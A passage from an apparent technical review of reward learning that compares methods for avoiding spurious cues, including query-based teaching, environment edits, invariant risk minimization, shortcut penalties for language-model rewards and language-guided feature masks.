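The last step is to weight the two sets of demonstrations differently. For the first set, ASQ gives the neglected feature a low rationality and all the others a high one. For the new set, it does the reverse. The laptop weight therefore comes mainly from the new demonstrations, and the other weights mainly from the old ones. Without this step, the old demonstrations would pull the laptop weight towards zero. The new ones could also distort the other weights, because someone who concentrates on the laptop may let the cup tilt.

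In simulation, a seven-jointed arm carried a cup past a laptop and a person. The simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations in which it ignored one or two of four features, then up to five more on request. Merker and colleagues took the 20 test trajectories that the learned reward scored highest and measured their true reward. When the teacher had neglected one feature, ASQ did better than requests about randomly chosen features and almost as well as a version that was given the neglected features. With two neglected features, it still did better than random requests, by an amount that varied with the combination. It gained least when the neglected feature was height above the table, because demonstrations that took account of the other three features often did well on height anyway. In the extra demonstrations, the simulated teacher ignored everything except the requested features. Merker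 and colleagues call this assumption cautious, since a real person would still pay some attention to the rest, but it also matches the pattern that the weighting assumes.

### What happened with real teachers

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm to carry a mug. Merker and colleagues told them all four aims beforehand: keep the mug upright, keep it close to the table, and stay away from electronics and from people. Each participant taught under three conditions, in which the robot asked for demonstrations without comment, first carried out the movement it currently rated best, or named the feature it was unsure about. It always named the right one. The experiment therefore tested whether such explanations help people teach, not whether the robot can find the neglected feature in real people's demonstrations.

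| Request | Change in true reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| After seeing the robot's movement | −0.016 |
| After an explanation | +0.021 |

The explanation condition differed significantly from each of the other conditions (p < 0.001). The scale runs from the worst to the best test trajectory, so the improvement was about 2% of the range. Without an explanation, the extra teaching made the reward slightly worse.

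Most of this result depends on the weighting, which Merker and colleagues applied only in the explanation condition. When they trained on the same explained demonstrations without the weighting, the change was −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When they applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183), though the explanation condition still did slightly better. They argue that the weighting is justified only if the robot has told people what to focus on, because otherwise it would be guessing what they were focusing on. Although this is reasonable, the experiment provides good evidence for the weighting but only weak evidence that explanations led to more informative demonstrations.

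The explanations led participants to vary more in the features that the robot had *not* mentioned. When it asked about the distance to people, for example, the spread in laptop distance was 3.4 times as large as with no guidance. This is the side effect that the weighting is meant to account for, and it would explain why the unweighted reward got worse. The average distance to the named object hardly changed, but its spread between participants grew from 0.022 to 0.099 for people and from 0.062 to 0.137 for the laptop. Merker and colleagues found that participants could reasonably interpret the request in two ways. Some showed the robot how to work at a safe distance from the laptop and ended up closer to it than before, and others kept as far away as they could.

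Explanations didn't make teaching noticeably easier. Average scores on a standard workload questionnaire were 28.1 with no guidance, 28.3 after seeing the robot's movement and 25.6 after an explanation, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.48). Demonstrations took about as long in each condition. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred seeing the robot's movement, and two preferred no guidance. Those who preferred seeing the movement said it gave them something concrete to fix, but participants in that condition often misjudged which feature the robot had wrong.

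ASQ detects features that a person neglects, but it can't detect a false cue that never varies. If every box a person picks is large and red, neither size nor colour varies, so both look carefully attended to and the robot has no reason to ask about either. Only the language model's filter could then remove colour. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation treats the features' variances as independent, although features are often correlated in practice.

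### From more demonstrations to targeted comparisons

ASQ also asks for more demonstrations from the person who had trouble giving them the first time, so in *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues use comparisons instead. Ordinary active preference learning would start from the weights that the demonstrations suggest. It could be confidently wrong about the features the teacher neglected, and its first questions would then have to correct that error. The new method edits the starting beliefs to keep what the demonstrations revealed about features the teacher attended to, treat every weight on a neglected feature as equally plausible, and hold the weights on irrelevant features near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so choosing questions by information gain leads to questions about them. This addresses the weakness that probably hurt information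 gain in Chen and colleagues' tests, where the learner could be confidently wrong about something and not ask about it.

In simulation, this starting point improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the edited beliefs and a spoken explanation each improved the learned reward significantly, and they worked better together.

However, the explanation introduces a new assumption, because the question separates the cues only if the listener does as the robot asks. When the robot asks someone to focus on the distance to a person, its model assumes that no other feature influenced the answer, but the two trajectories can still differ in other ways. Suppose one path stays far from the person but crosses the laptop, and the other passes closer to the person and avoids the laptop. Someone who can't help noticing the laptop picks the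 second path, and the robot infers that it may go near people.

### Moving the objects while the robot's motion stays fixed

Changing the scene itself doesn't rely on anyone's attention in this way. In an ordinary feature trace, the arm moves away from everything near the laptop as well as from the laptop itself. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) instead have the robot replay the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion is acceptable. Since the motion never changes, only the moved object can explain the correction. Their method, FERRET (Feature Learning from Environmental and Robot-Relational Edit Traces), learns from both ordinary feature traces and environment edits. People edit a virtual scene in extended reality, where a robot in a bad position can't break anything.

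Suppose a cup stands next to the laptop, and the feature to be learned is a·n_L + b·n_C, where n_L is nearness to the laptop and n_C is nearness to the cup. The robot's arm may move away from both objects at once, just as it may always rise while moving away from the laptop, so a trace of its movement may show only that a + b is positive. If the person instead moves the laptop away and leaves the cup in place, n_L falls and n_C stays the same, so a must be positive for the feature to fall.

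The value of b follows from FERL's assumption that every trace runs from the feature's highest value to its lowest. The cup is near the robot's path throughout. If b were positive, removing the cup as well would lower the feature further, so the trace would not have ended at the lowest value. If b were negative, removing the cup at the start would have raised the feature, so the trace would not have begun at the highest value. So b is zero, and the robot learns to avoid only the laptop.

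Ngui and colleagues tested this arrangement with several models. Their *relational* model describes each object by the position of the robot's hand relative to it, its type, and attributes such as open, fragile or hot. One small network scores each object separately, and a smooth maximum combines the scores. Moving the laptop to the left changes the laptop's description in the same way as moving the hand to the right, but it leaves the cup's description unchanged. Their *graph* models receive the objects' positions and learn the relations between them.

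| Model | Learned from moving the robot | Learned from moving the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| FERL | High values around both objects | Did not link the feature to the laptop |
| Graph models | High values around both objects | An area wider than the true one |
| Relational model | High values around both objects | Close to the true feature |

Every model failed when given traces of the robot's own movement, so a better network could not make up for the missing information. The right information was not enough by itself, because only the relational model came close when the models were given traces of the laptop. That model had the help of relations that the researchers had worked out by hand.

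Some preferences can't be taught by moving the arm. One example is keeping a cup on the table away from the laptop, since the distance between the two stays the same wherever the arm goes. Other preferences depend on an object's state, as in another test where the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. Ngui and colleagues added traces with a closed cup, along which the feature was supposed to stay constant, and the graph models learned almost perfectly that a closed cup doesn't matter. FERL, which receives no information about whether a cup is open, learned the same feature for open and closed cups.

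Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and ran no user study. They knew that the laptop was the cause, so they moved it. Someone who clears away the laptop and the cup together, as people do when they tidy a table, would bring back the ambiguity that the method is meant to remove. Ngui and colleagues plan to study how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene.

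## The view that invariance across environments can replace human input

A question that separates two cues is useful only if someone suspects that the learner might confuse them, or at least lets the search for questions vary the misleading one. Supporters of invariance methods believe that an algorithm can find false cues without such help, by comparing data collected under different conditions. They call the data collected under one set of conditions an *environment*, so data from two warehouses, two years or two demonstrators could form two environments. If size predicts people's choices equally well in every environment, while colour predicts them better in some than in others, size is more likely to be what people care about. The algorithm needs a record of which environment each example came from, but nobody has to name a feature, give a reason or answer an extra question.

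Most of this work builds on invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues developed in a 2019 paper of the same name. Their opening example is a classifier that learns to tell pictures of cows from pictures of camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the classifier learns to label green landscapes as cows and misclassifies a cow on a beach. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in pictures from one country and 90% in pictures from another, the difference shows that the link between cows and grass depends on location. Researchers usually destroy this evidence by shuffling all their data together before training.

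Arjovsky and colleagues justify IRM by arguing that the causes of an outcome keep producing it in the same way when other parts of the system change, whereas a cue that merely accompanies the outcome may stop doing so. They compare this to physics, where one law describes both a falling apple and the planets and therefore probably holds elsewhere. They state that, for a broad class of changes, a predictor has the lowest possible worst-case error exactly when it uses only the direct causes of the outcome.

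### Two warehouses

Suppose annotators in two warehouses compare pairs of boxes. Each pair has a large box and a small one, and one of the two is red and the other blue. The annotators pick the larger box 75% of the time in both warehouses. They pick the red box 90% of the time in the first warehouse and 80% of the time in the second. For simplicity, assume red is equally common among the large and the small boxes they pick.

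A Bradley-Terry reward that uses a single cue fits best when its predicted probability, σ(w), equals the observed share p, so the best weight w is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

| Cue | First warehouse | Second warehouse | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 75%, weight 1.10 | 75%, weight 1.10 | 75%, weight 1.10 |
| Colour | 90%, weight 2.20 | 80%, weight 1.39 | 85%, weight 1.73 |

On the pooled data, colour is the better predictor. A learner that uses both cues gives size a weight of 1.10 and colour a weight of 1.73, so it picks the red box whenever the cues disagree. In a third warehouse, where people picked the red box only 10% of the time, this learner would be right 10% of the time. A learner that used only size would still be right 75% of the time, if people there cared about size as much as people elsewhere did.

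Training for the worst case doesn't solve the problem, because colour is still right 80% of the time in the warehouse where it does worse. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, worst-case training amounts to minimising a weighted average of the errors in the training environments, so it has the same weakness as pooling.

The invariance criterion instead requires a feature's best weight to be the same in both warehouses. The best weight for size is 1.10 in both, but the best weight for colour is 2.20 in one and 1.39 in the other, so the criterion keeps size and drops colour. Arjovsky and colleagues used the same percentages in an image task with coloured digits. After they reversed the link between colour and label, IRM was right 66.9% of the time and ordinary training was right 17.1% of the time.

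The example implicitly assumes that colour is correlated with something else that influenced the annotators and that the learner can't see. If annotators had looked only at size and picked the larger box 75% of the time, colour could not have matched their choices more often than that. Perhaps the red boxes come from a supplier that makes sturdier boxes, in which case a learner that drops colour also loses information about sturdiness. Arjovsky and colleagues make the related point that when people label pictures, what they see usually causes the label they give, so the link from picture to label is often stable and ordinary training often works well.

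### From two levels of optimisation to one penalty

IRM splits a predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. Write Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) for the average loss in environment e. The aim is then to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: for every environment e, w minimises Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all classifiers w̄

This is a two-level problem, because checking the constraint for any candidate Φ requires solving another optimisation problem in each environment. That is impractical for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty that measures how far w is from being the best classifier in each environment.

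The obvious penalty, the squared distance between w and the best classifier, is hard to minimise correctly by gradient descent. Suppose the representation passes on size unchanged and multiplies colour by a number c. The right answer is c = 0. In the first warehouse, the best weight on the scaled colour is 2.20/c, which is 22 when c is 0.1 and 220 when c is 0.01. The distance from a classifier that ignores colour therefore grows without limit as c approaches zero, then drops to zero at c = 0, so gradient descent can't reach the right answer by small steps. It can also make the penalty small by increasing c, which moves away from the right answer, because 2.20/c shrinks as c grows.

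Arjovsky and colleagues instead measure the slope of the loss at w. If w is the best classifier in an environment, the slope is zero, because no small change would reduce the loss. In the example, for a classifier that gives size a weight of 1.10 and colour a weight of zero, the size of the slope is 0.30c in the first warehouse and 0.225c in the second. Both fall smoothly to zero as c approaches zero.

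One loophole remains. The learner could divide every feature by 1,000 and multiply every weight in w by 1,000. The predictions would stay the same, but the slope with respect to w would be 1,000 times smaller. To close the loophole, Arjovsky and colleagues fix w and let only Φ change. This costs nothing in principle, since Φ can absorb any rescaling. They also prove that for linear predictors a single fixed number is enough, so w can simply be 1 and Φ can output the prediction itself. The practical version of IRM is then to

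minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ( d/dw Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1 )² ] over Φ

The penalty checks whether multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would improve the fit in some environment. The designer chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy the learner should give up for invariance.

For a reward that uses only colour, with weight c, the derivative in the penalty is c(σ(c) − p). At the pooled weight of 1.73, it is 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.90) = −0.087 in the first warehouse and +0.087 in the second, so the squares sum to 0.015. The penalty for a size weight of 1.10 is zero. However, the total loss before the penalty is 0.85 for colour and 1.12 for size, so λ has to exceed about 19 before size has the lower penalised loss. If the learner can use both cues, only two sets of weights bring the penalty to zero in both warehouses: 1.10 for size and zero for colour, or zero for both. The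 second set has a higher loss because it predicts nothing.

The result depends on how much the environments differ. If annotators picked the red box 86% of the time in one warehouse and 84% in the other, the penalty on the pooled colour weight would be 25 times smaller, and in a modest sample the difference could easily be chance. Two random halves of one dataset would differ only by sampling noise. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, states that the false correlations must vary between environments while the relation that matters stays fixed. Its experiments meet the first condition by using training sets built to have false correlations of different strengths.

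Arjovsky and colleagues also estimate how many environments a linear learner needs. If the input has d dimensions and the representation keeps r of them, their theorem requires about d − r + d/r environments. With ten input dimensions, the learner would need about seven environments if the representation kept five dimensions and 19 if it kept one. They consider this estimate pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments, but they could not prove a similar guarantee for neural networks.

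### Treating experts as environments

Learning from comparisons is already a prediction problem, so the penalty applies directly to a Bradley-Terry reward. Applying it to demonstrations takes more work because they have no labels for a classifier to predict.

Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, treat each expert, or each group of similar experts, as an environment. They assume that all the experts do the same task well but have different personal preferences, such as liking or avoiding motorways. They treat these preferences as interventions on the process that produces the demonstrations, much as a change of warehouse altered the link between colour and choice. A learner that pools the demonstrations may reward motorway driving only because the driver who likes motorways supplied most of the data. To avoid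 this, the reward should keep only what explains good behaviour equally well for every expert. This aim assumes that the experts' personal preferences are not part of the task. The approach also allows environments to differ in their starting states or dynamics (the rules by which the world responds to actions).

The penalty takes a simple form in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The reward is ψ · φ(s), where a neural network computes the features φ of each state s and ψ holds their weights. The slope of the loss is then the same feature gap that ordinary training closes, and Ovinnikov and colleagues square it for each expert e:

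Dₑ = ‖ average φ in expert e's demonstrations − average φ predicted by the model ‖²

Suppose two drivers supply equal amounts of data. Both always reach the destination, but one drives ten miles on the motorway per trip and the other drives none. A model fitted to the pooled data predicts five motorway miles and one arrival per trip. These predictions match the pooled averages, so ordinary training would stop. For the individual drivers, the gaps between data and prediction are +5 and −5 for motorway miles and zero for arrival. The squared motorway gaps add up to 50, so the penalty pushes the feature network to represent arrival and give less weight to motorway miles.

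The first of their two algorithms is for worlds with a limited number of states. For each expert in turn, it finds the best policy under the current reward by *value iteration*, which repeatedly updates the value of every state. It then computes the gap between the policy's features and the expert's, and adjusts the feature network to improve the match and reduce the penalty.

The formula in their appendix doesn't quite do this. Let C be the difference between how often the expert and the model visit each state. For a single feature, with φ listing its value in every state, the penalty is (C · φ)² and its gradient is 2(C · φ)C. Following this gradient would change the feature's value only in states that the expert and the model visit at different rates. The appendix instead gives 2‖C‖²φ, which would shrink the feature's value in every state by the same proportion.

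Ovinnikov and colleagues tested this algorithm in a grid world where the agent has to travel from the bottom left corner to the top right. Three groups of experts each took a different path, and the first group supplied most of the data. The paper's text gives 40, 10 and 1 trajectories for the three groups, but the figure caption gives 400, 25 and 3, so the first path makes up 78% of the pooled data by the first count and 93% by the second. Without the invariance penalty, the learned reward was high mainly along the recorded paths, and an ordinary penalty on large weights made little difference. With the invariance penalty, the reward reflected all three paths, more so at the higher of the two strengths tested.

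In a second grid world, five groups of 50 trajectories all moved towards a goal on the right. A penalty that only smooths the reward gave a simpler reward but missed the steady increase towards the goal, which the invariance penalty recovered. Ovinnikov and colleagues show both results as maps of the learned reward. They expect such rewards to work better if someone adds obstacles, but they did not test this in the grid worlds.

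### Telling experts from imitators

Value iteration over every state is out of the question for a robot with many joints, so the second algorithm uses *adversarial imitation*. A policy tries to behave like the experts while a second network, the *discriminator*, learns to tell the experts' moves from the policy's. The policy earns reward for moves that the discriminator takes for an expert's, and the two networks improve in turn. The discriminator is an ordinary classifier that also serves as the reward function, so the IRM penalty applies to it directly:

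Lₑ = classification loss for expert e + λ · ( slope of that loss at w = 1 )²

Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023) introduced this idea a year earlier in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*. They illustrate the danger with a camera operator who chooses where to point the camera and is rewarded according to a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. If the classifier relies on landscapes, the operator may end up filming grass with no cow. Training pushes the policy toward whatever the discriminator overrates. The arm that Tien and colleagues studied came to spin in the same way.

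Ovinnikov and Buhmann assume that the training data come from different environments, which can be different experts or earlier versions of the policy whose moves the algorithm has stored. They also write that the environments need not be specified explicitly, which is hard to reconcile with how the penalty works. In the warehouse example, a colour weight of 1.73 has zero penalty on the pooled data, because people picked the red box 85% of the time overall. The penalty is nonzero only when it is computed separately for each warehouse.

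In their first experiment, a point travelled across a plane to a target, and each expert passed through a different intermediate goal. They tried four strengths of the penalty with two standard adversarial methods, GAIL and AIRL, and with four amounts of discriminator training. The penalty did better than no penalty in 16 of the 32 combinations, which does not support their claim of a consistent benefit. With the best strength chosen for each row of their table, the penalty did better in seven of eight rows. But even if the penalty had no effect, the best of four results with it would beat the single result without it in about six of the eight rows.

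Their second experiment is more convincing because they used the same penalty strength throughout. They tested four simulated walking and running robots with both adversarial methods and two reinforcement learning algorithms, and the invariance penalty increased the true reward in all 16 combinations. With GAIL and soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses stored experience, it raised the four-legged Ant's score from 2,163 to 4,291. A different penalty, which controls how sharply the discriminator's output changes with its input, raised the score to 3,292. But on the HalfCheetah robot with GAIL and the other learning algorithm, that alternative scored 4,118, compared with 2,788 for the invariance penalty.

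### Robots with altered bodies

These tests measured the policy trained alongside the discriminator, in the same conditions. A reward function should also be able to train a new policy when conditions change, and this was the main test in the 2024 work. Ovinnikov and colleagues first learned a reward for each of five robots from ten demonstrations. They then altered the simulated physics and used the learned reward to train a new policy from scratch. In separate tests, they added noise to the robot's body mass, joint range and motor range, and to the ground friction.

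The following scores are for AIRL with altered body mass, averaged over five random seeds. The smoothness penalty limits how quickly the reward can change with its input and does not use the differences between experts.

| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 | 3,168 |
| Walker2d | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 | 3,565 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 | 3,120 |
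| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 | 4,341 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 | 4,774 |

Ovinnikov and colleagues repeated the tests with GAIL and a third method, for all four physical changes. The invariance penalty gave the highest average in 55 of the 60 combinations of robot, method and change, and a higher average than no penalty in 58. It also helped in a lunar-landing game with altered gravity and wind. When they varied the size of the change in body mass, the penalty improved results for three of the five robots and did not worsen them for the other two.

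However, the comparison gave the invariance method more chances to do well. Ovinnikov and colleagues chose the penalty strengths separately for each task, trying four non-zero strengths of the invariance penalty with three settings of the smoothness penalty, one of which was zero. That allowed up to 12 combinations for the invariance method, against two for smoothness alone and one for no penalty. They judged performance by the true reward, which nobody has in a real reward-learning problem. They say the method's main limitation is that it has no automatic way to set the penalty strength. Some results also varied widely between runs. For GAIL on Humanoid, the average was 550 with a standard deviation of 1,692.

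Much of the gain may also have little to do with false cues, because the smoothness penalty alone accounted for most or all of the improvement for Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah. Ovinnikov and colleagues created the demonstrations by adding random noise to the actions of a trained policy for each robot, with a 30% chance at every step, rather than by using experts with different preferences. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty can help with noisy demonstrations and altered physics, but it provides little evidence about the case that motivates the method, in which one driver likes motorways and another doesn't.

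Ovinnikov and colleagues also found that the invariance penalty had no significant effect on the policy that learned alongside the discriminator. In 2024, the penalty helped only when a new policy learned from the finished reward. This is difficult to reconcile with the 2023 experiments.

The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related use of the penalty in the *critic*, the network that estimates how much reward will follow from a state. The critic keeps features whose estimates are consistent across environments. This can make a policy more robust once a reward exists, but estimating the reward more reliably won't correct a reward that favours a false cue.

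### Letting the learner choose the conditions

Ovinnikov and colleagues used whatever variety the demonstrations contained. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) look for more useful variety by having the learner choose the dynamics under which the expert demonstrates. The expert's reward stays the same throughout, so the learner looks for the one reward that explains the behaviour under all the chosen dynamics.

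Suppose a person always guides a robot arm around the left side of a table, which is quicker and avoids a laptop on the right. A reward for speed and a reward for avoiding the laptop both explain the demonstrations. If a stiff joint then makes the left side the slower route and the person still goes left, only the reward for avoiding the laptop explains the choice. Villin and colleagues cite earlier proofs that as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can resolve this kind of ambiguity.

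Their learner begins by requesting demonstrations under each of the available dynamics in turn, until it has a reliable first estimate of the reward. After that, it chooses the dynamics that offer the most information relative to what it already has. In their notation, H_P measures how much a demonstration under dynamics P reveals about each reward weight, and H_k is the total after k rounds. The information gain is the largest ratio of the first to the second:

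g(P) = ‖ H_k^(−1/2) H_P H_k^(−1/2) ‖

Suppose the learner has 10 units of information about the weight on speed and 1 unit about the weight on the laptop. One choice of dynamics would add 5 units about speed, for a gain of 5/10 = 0.5. Another would add 2 units about the laptop, for a gain of 2/1 = 2. The learner chooses the second, even though it offers less information in total. (When H_k has no inverse, because some parts of the reward have no effect on behaviour under any available dynamics, a generalised inverse takes its place.)

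Villin and colleagues prove that, after the first phase, the error under the worst of the available dynamics falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. This rate does not depend on the number of available dynamics. In their experiments, the method needed as few as one-fifth as many demonstrations as the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

This is a stronger theoretical result than IRM offers for neural networks, but it requires more prior knowledge. The reward has to be a weighted sum of features the learner already knows, and the expert has to behave optimally, apart from a known amount of randomness. If the expert falls short of this, an error proportional to the shortfall remains. Someone also has to demonstrate the task in every round, and someone has to be able to change the dynamics easily. The method therefore reduces human input but does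 not replace it. It is more like CRED, which searches for revealing scenes, than like an algorithm that finds false cues in data people have already collected.

### Invariance in language-model rewards

Preference data for language models rarely come in groups that differ in a useful way. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, add that IRM and similar methods usually need labels for the misleading attributes, which are hard to obtain for such data. They propose PRISM, which uses no environments. It starts from changes that should not affect the reward, such as making an answer longer or more flattering, and trains the reward model to be insensitive to them.

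PRISM scores every answer on each *shortcut*, its term for a misleading attribute. It counts characters to measure length and different words to measure variety of vocabulary. For sycophancy, GPT-4o rates how much the answer flatters or agrees with the user, from 0 to 10. The training loss is, in essence,

−log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − λ₁K ) + λ₂ Σⱼ corr(r, shortcut j)²

where K measures how similar the two answers are on the shortcuts. It is 1 when their scores are identical and close to zero when they are very different. The first term therefore demands a wider gap in reward when the shortcuts can't explain the choice. This is a mild demand, because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1 during training. The second term penalises any correlation between the reward and a shortcut across a batch of answers. A correlation of 0.5 with length would add 0.25λ₂ to the loss.

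On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, PRISM scored 87.8%, against 83.6% for a plain Bradley-Terry model based on the same language model and 87.0% for the best competing method. On RM-Bench, which includes subtle differences in style and content, PRISM had the highest average, 71.0% against 70.1% for the next best, but it scored only 46.9% on the hard pairs, where one competitor reached 53.0%. The competing methods learned from different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. More direct evidence is that reward clearly correlated with length, tone and sycophancy in a plain Bradley-Terry model, while these correlations were close to zero with PRISM.

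PRISM also depends on human input. Someone had to decide that length and flattery are shortcuts, and PRISM can't penalise a false cue that nobody listed, because it has no score for it. The list can also be wrong. Ye and colleagues include creativity and helpfulness among the attributes that GPT-4o scores for the method, although most people would want the reward to increase with helpfulness. Even some correlation between length and reward may be right, because longer answers are sometimes more complete.

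Arjovsky and colleagues distinguish discovering unknown invariances, which is the purpose of IRM, from enforcing known ones, which engineers already do by designing a network or editing its training data. Recent work on language-model rewards mostly enforces known invariances. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) names response length and style as the cues to suppress. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has a language model rewrite answers so that only the irrelevant features change, then trains the reward model to treat the two versions as a tie.

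## The view that language models or edited data can state what is irrelevant

Making a reward function ignore colour is easy once someone has identified colour as irrelevant. Invariant risk minimization can discover this only if the link between colour and people's choices differs between environments. People can say it directly, but they have to think of colour first, and the list of irrelevant features in an ordinary kitchen has no obvious end. Some researchers therefore ask a language model, since ordinary text already contains the knowledge that a box's colour doesn't affect how much it holds. Others edit a training example without changing its quality, then train the reward function to score both versions alike.

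Both options require less human input than rationales or disambiguating queries, and neither requires data from several environments. They also specify what doesn't matter, which most rationales leave out. A language model can easily go through a list of a hundred items. The weakness is that nobody has checked the answer with the person whose preferences the robot is learning.

### Hiding irrelevant objects from the robot

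Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, applied the idea to imitation learning. Their method, language-guided abstraction (LGA), first turns the camera image into a text list of the objects in view. Given this list and a task such as fetching a fruit, a language model picks the relevant objects. LGA then converts the selection into an image in which the pixels of relevant objects are 1 and all others are 0. For the fruit task, these images omit a brush lying next to an orange, so a robot trained on them can't learn movements that depend on the brush. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024), which builds on LGA, phrases the selection step as a direct question about which features of the scene matter for the task.

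The simulated test environment had 29 kinds of objects and 81 colours and textures. GPT-4 answered yes or no to whether each object type or feature belonged in the mask. Some of the 13 tasks required a little reasoning, such as picking up something to drink water out of, or a consonant with a warm colour. With 10 to 50 demonstrations, robots trained on the masked images succeeded more often than robots trained by standard imitation methods, and did about as well as robots whose masks came from people. In a study with 18 participants, correcting a list GPT-4 had filled in took significantly less time than typing one from scratch (p < 0.001).

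LGA also held up better when the researchers changed the objects' colours after training or added a distracting object. But the paper's first three authors chose which objects counted as correct for each task. The results therefore show that GPT-4's answers mostly matched those of three researchers on questions such as what can hold water. Most people would agree about that too, so these tasks are an easy test of whether a language model can identify what a particular person wants.

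The researchers also tried LGA on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, with one demonstration each of fetching fruit and throwing away a drink. It completed both tasks consistently. Most failures came from the first step, when the software found an object but couldn't describe it well. The method depends on features that software can detect and words can describe, and Peng and colleagues name relative position as one that may be hard to capture this way.

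### Comparing the demonstration with what the robot would have done

A reward often depends on relative position. Someone watering a plant cares about the height of the can above the pot, and a mask over objects can't express that. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) introduce a method called ALGAE in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*. It uses a language model to propose such features and write the code that measures them.

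ALGAE starts with a reward that has too few features and computes the best trajectory under that reward. If the only feature is distance to the goal, a robot arm carrying coffee takes the direct route over the laptop, while the person's demonstration goes around it. ALGAE gives GPT-4o both trajectories and a description of the task and scene, and asks for the feature most likely to explain the difference. GPT-4o names distance to the laptop and writes code for it, and inverse reinforcement learning then fits new weights for both features. The process repeats until the robot's best trajectory is close enough to the demonstration.

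GPT-4o thus replaces the lesson that a person gives in FERL. Adding one feature at a time also limits how many explanations fit the same demonstrations.

Peng and colleagues scored the learned behaviour from 0 for the worst trajectory to 1 for the best. When the goal moved after training, ALGAE scored between 0.99 and 1.00 in three small mazes and 0.90 in a simulated task where an arm had to keep a mug away from a laptop. In the simulations, the program decided when to stop by comparing the two trajectories using the true features. This step would be harder in a home, because a real robot wouldn't know those features. The researchers suggest that a person should ideally make this judgement.

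Comparing the trajectories shows how they differ, but not which difference explains the user's preference. The detour around the laptop is also longer and more curved than the direct route, and it may pass farther from a person. GPT-4o has to use background knowledge to pick the laptop from among these differences, and it would probably pick the wrong one if the user just likes curved movements.

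### A penalty instead of a deletion

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) applies the mask to reward learning. In its task, a robot arm hands over a mug near a table, a laptop and a person. The state has 19 numbers: three for the position of the hand, nine for its rotation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. Each demonstration comes with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop." GPT-4o takes the instruction and a description of the state as input and marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). For this instruction, the mask should keep the positions of the hand and the laptop and drop the rest.

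The simplest way to use the mask would be to set every irrelevant number to zero. Hwang and colleagues call this explicit masking, and they avoid it because a single wrong 0 removes information that the reward can never recover. Their own method leaves all 19 numbers in place and penalises the reward for responding to the irrelevant ones:

L_mask = Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · | r(s with number j disturbed) − r(s) |

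Here s runs over the states in the demonstrations, mⱼ is the mask's entry for number j, and the disturbance is random noise between 0 and 1. Training minimises the usual loss for maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning plus λ times L_mask.

When the reward is linear, the method is the *lasso*, a standard penalty on the absolute size of the weights, applied only to the numbers marked irrelevant. If number j has weight wⱼ, adding noise ε to it changes the reward by wⱼε. The noise averages ½, so the expected penalty is ½|wⱼ|.

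In the earlier example, the annotator picks a large red box over a small blue one 88% of the time. If the mask marks colour as irrelevant, moving weight from colour to size lowers the penalty without changing the fit. Any positive λ therefore gives size a weight of 2 and colour a weight of 0, and the robot learns to choose by size.

Now suppose the mask wrongly marks size as irrelevant, but the training pairs differ only in size and people pick the larger box 88% of the time. Explicit masking leaves the robot guessing. With the penalty and a λ of 0.2, counted once per choice, the weight on size settles at 1.27 instead of 2, and the robot predicts that people will pick the larger box 78% of the time. The data have partly overruled the mask. If λ is above about 0.76, the penalty is too strong for that, and size loses all its weight, just as it does under explicit masking. (Hwang and colleagues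 used a λ of 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot. Their reward is a neural network and their penalty adds up over whole trajectories, so those values can't be compared with the ones here.)

### What the masks achieved

Hwang and colleagues simulated people who cared about up to five features, including the distance to the laptop and the angle of the mug. A person could want more of each feature, want less of it or not care about it, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences, excluding the case where the person cares about none of them. A single network learned all the preferences, taking the instruction as an extra input. The main baseline was the same network without masks. It could learn from the instruction which numbers to ignore, but its training didn't require it to.

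The researchers scored each reward by how often it picked the better of two unseen trajectories. Masked IRL matched or beat the baseline throughout, by up to 15%. The baseline needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well. Explicit masking worked well with perfect masks but poorly with GPT-4o's, and its disadvantage grew with more demonstrations. This fits the researchers' explanation that the data can't correct a bad mask under explicit masking.

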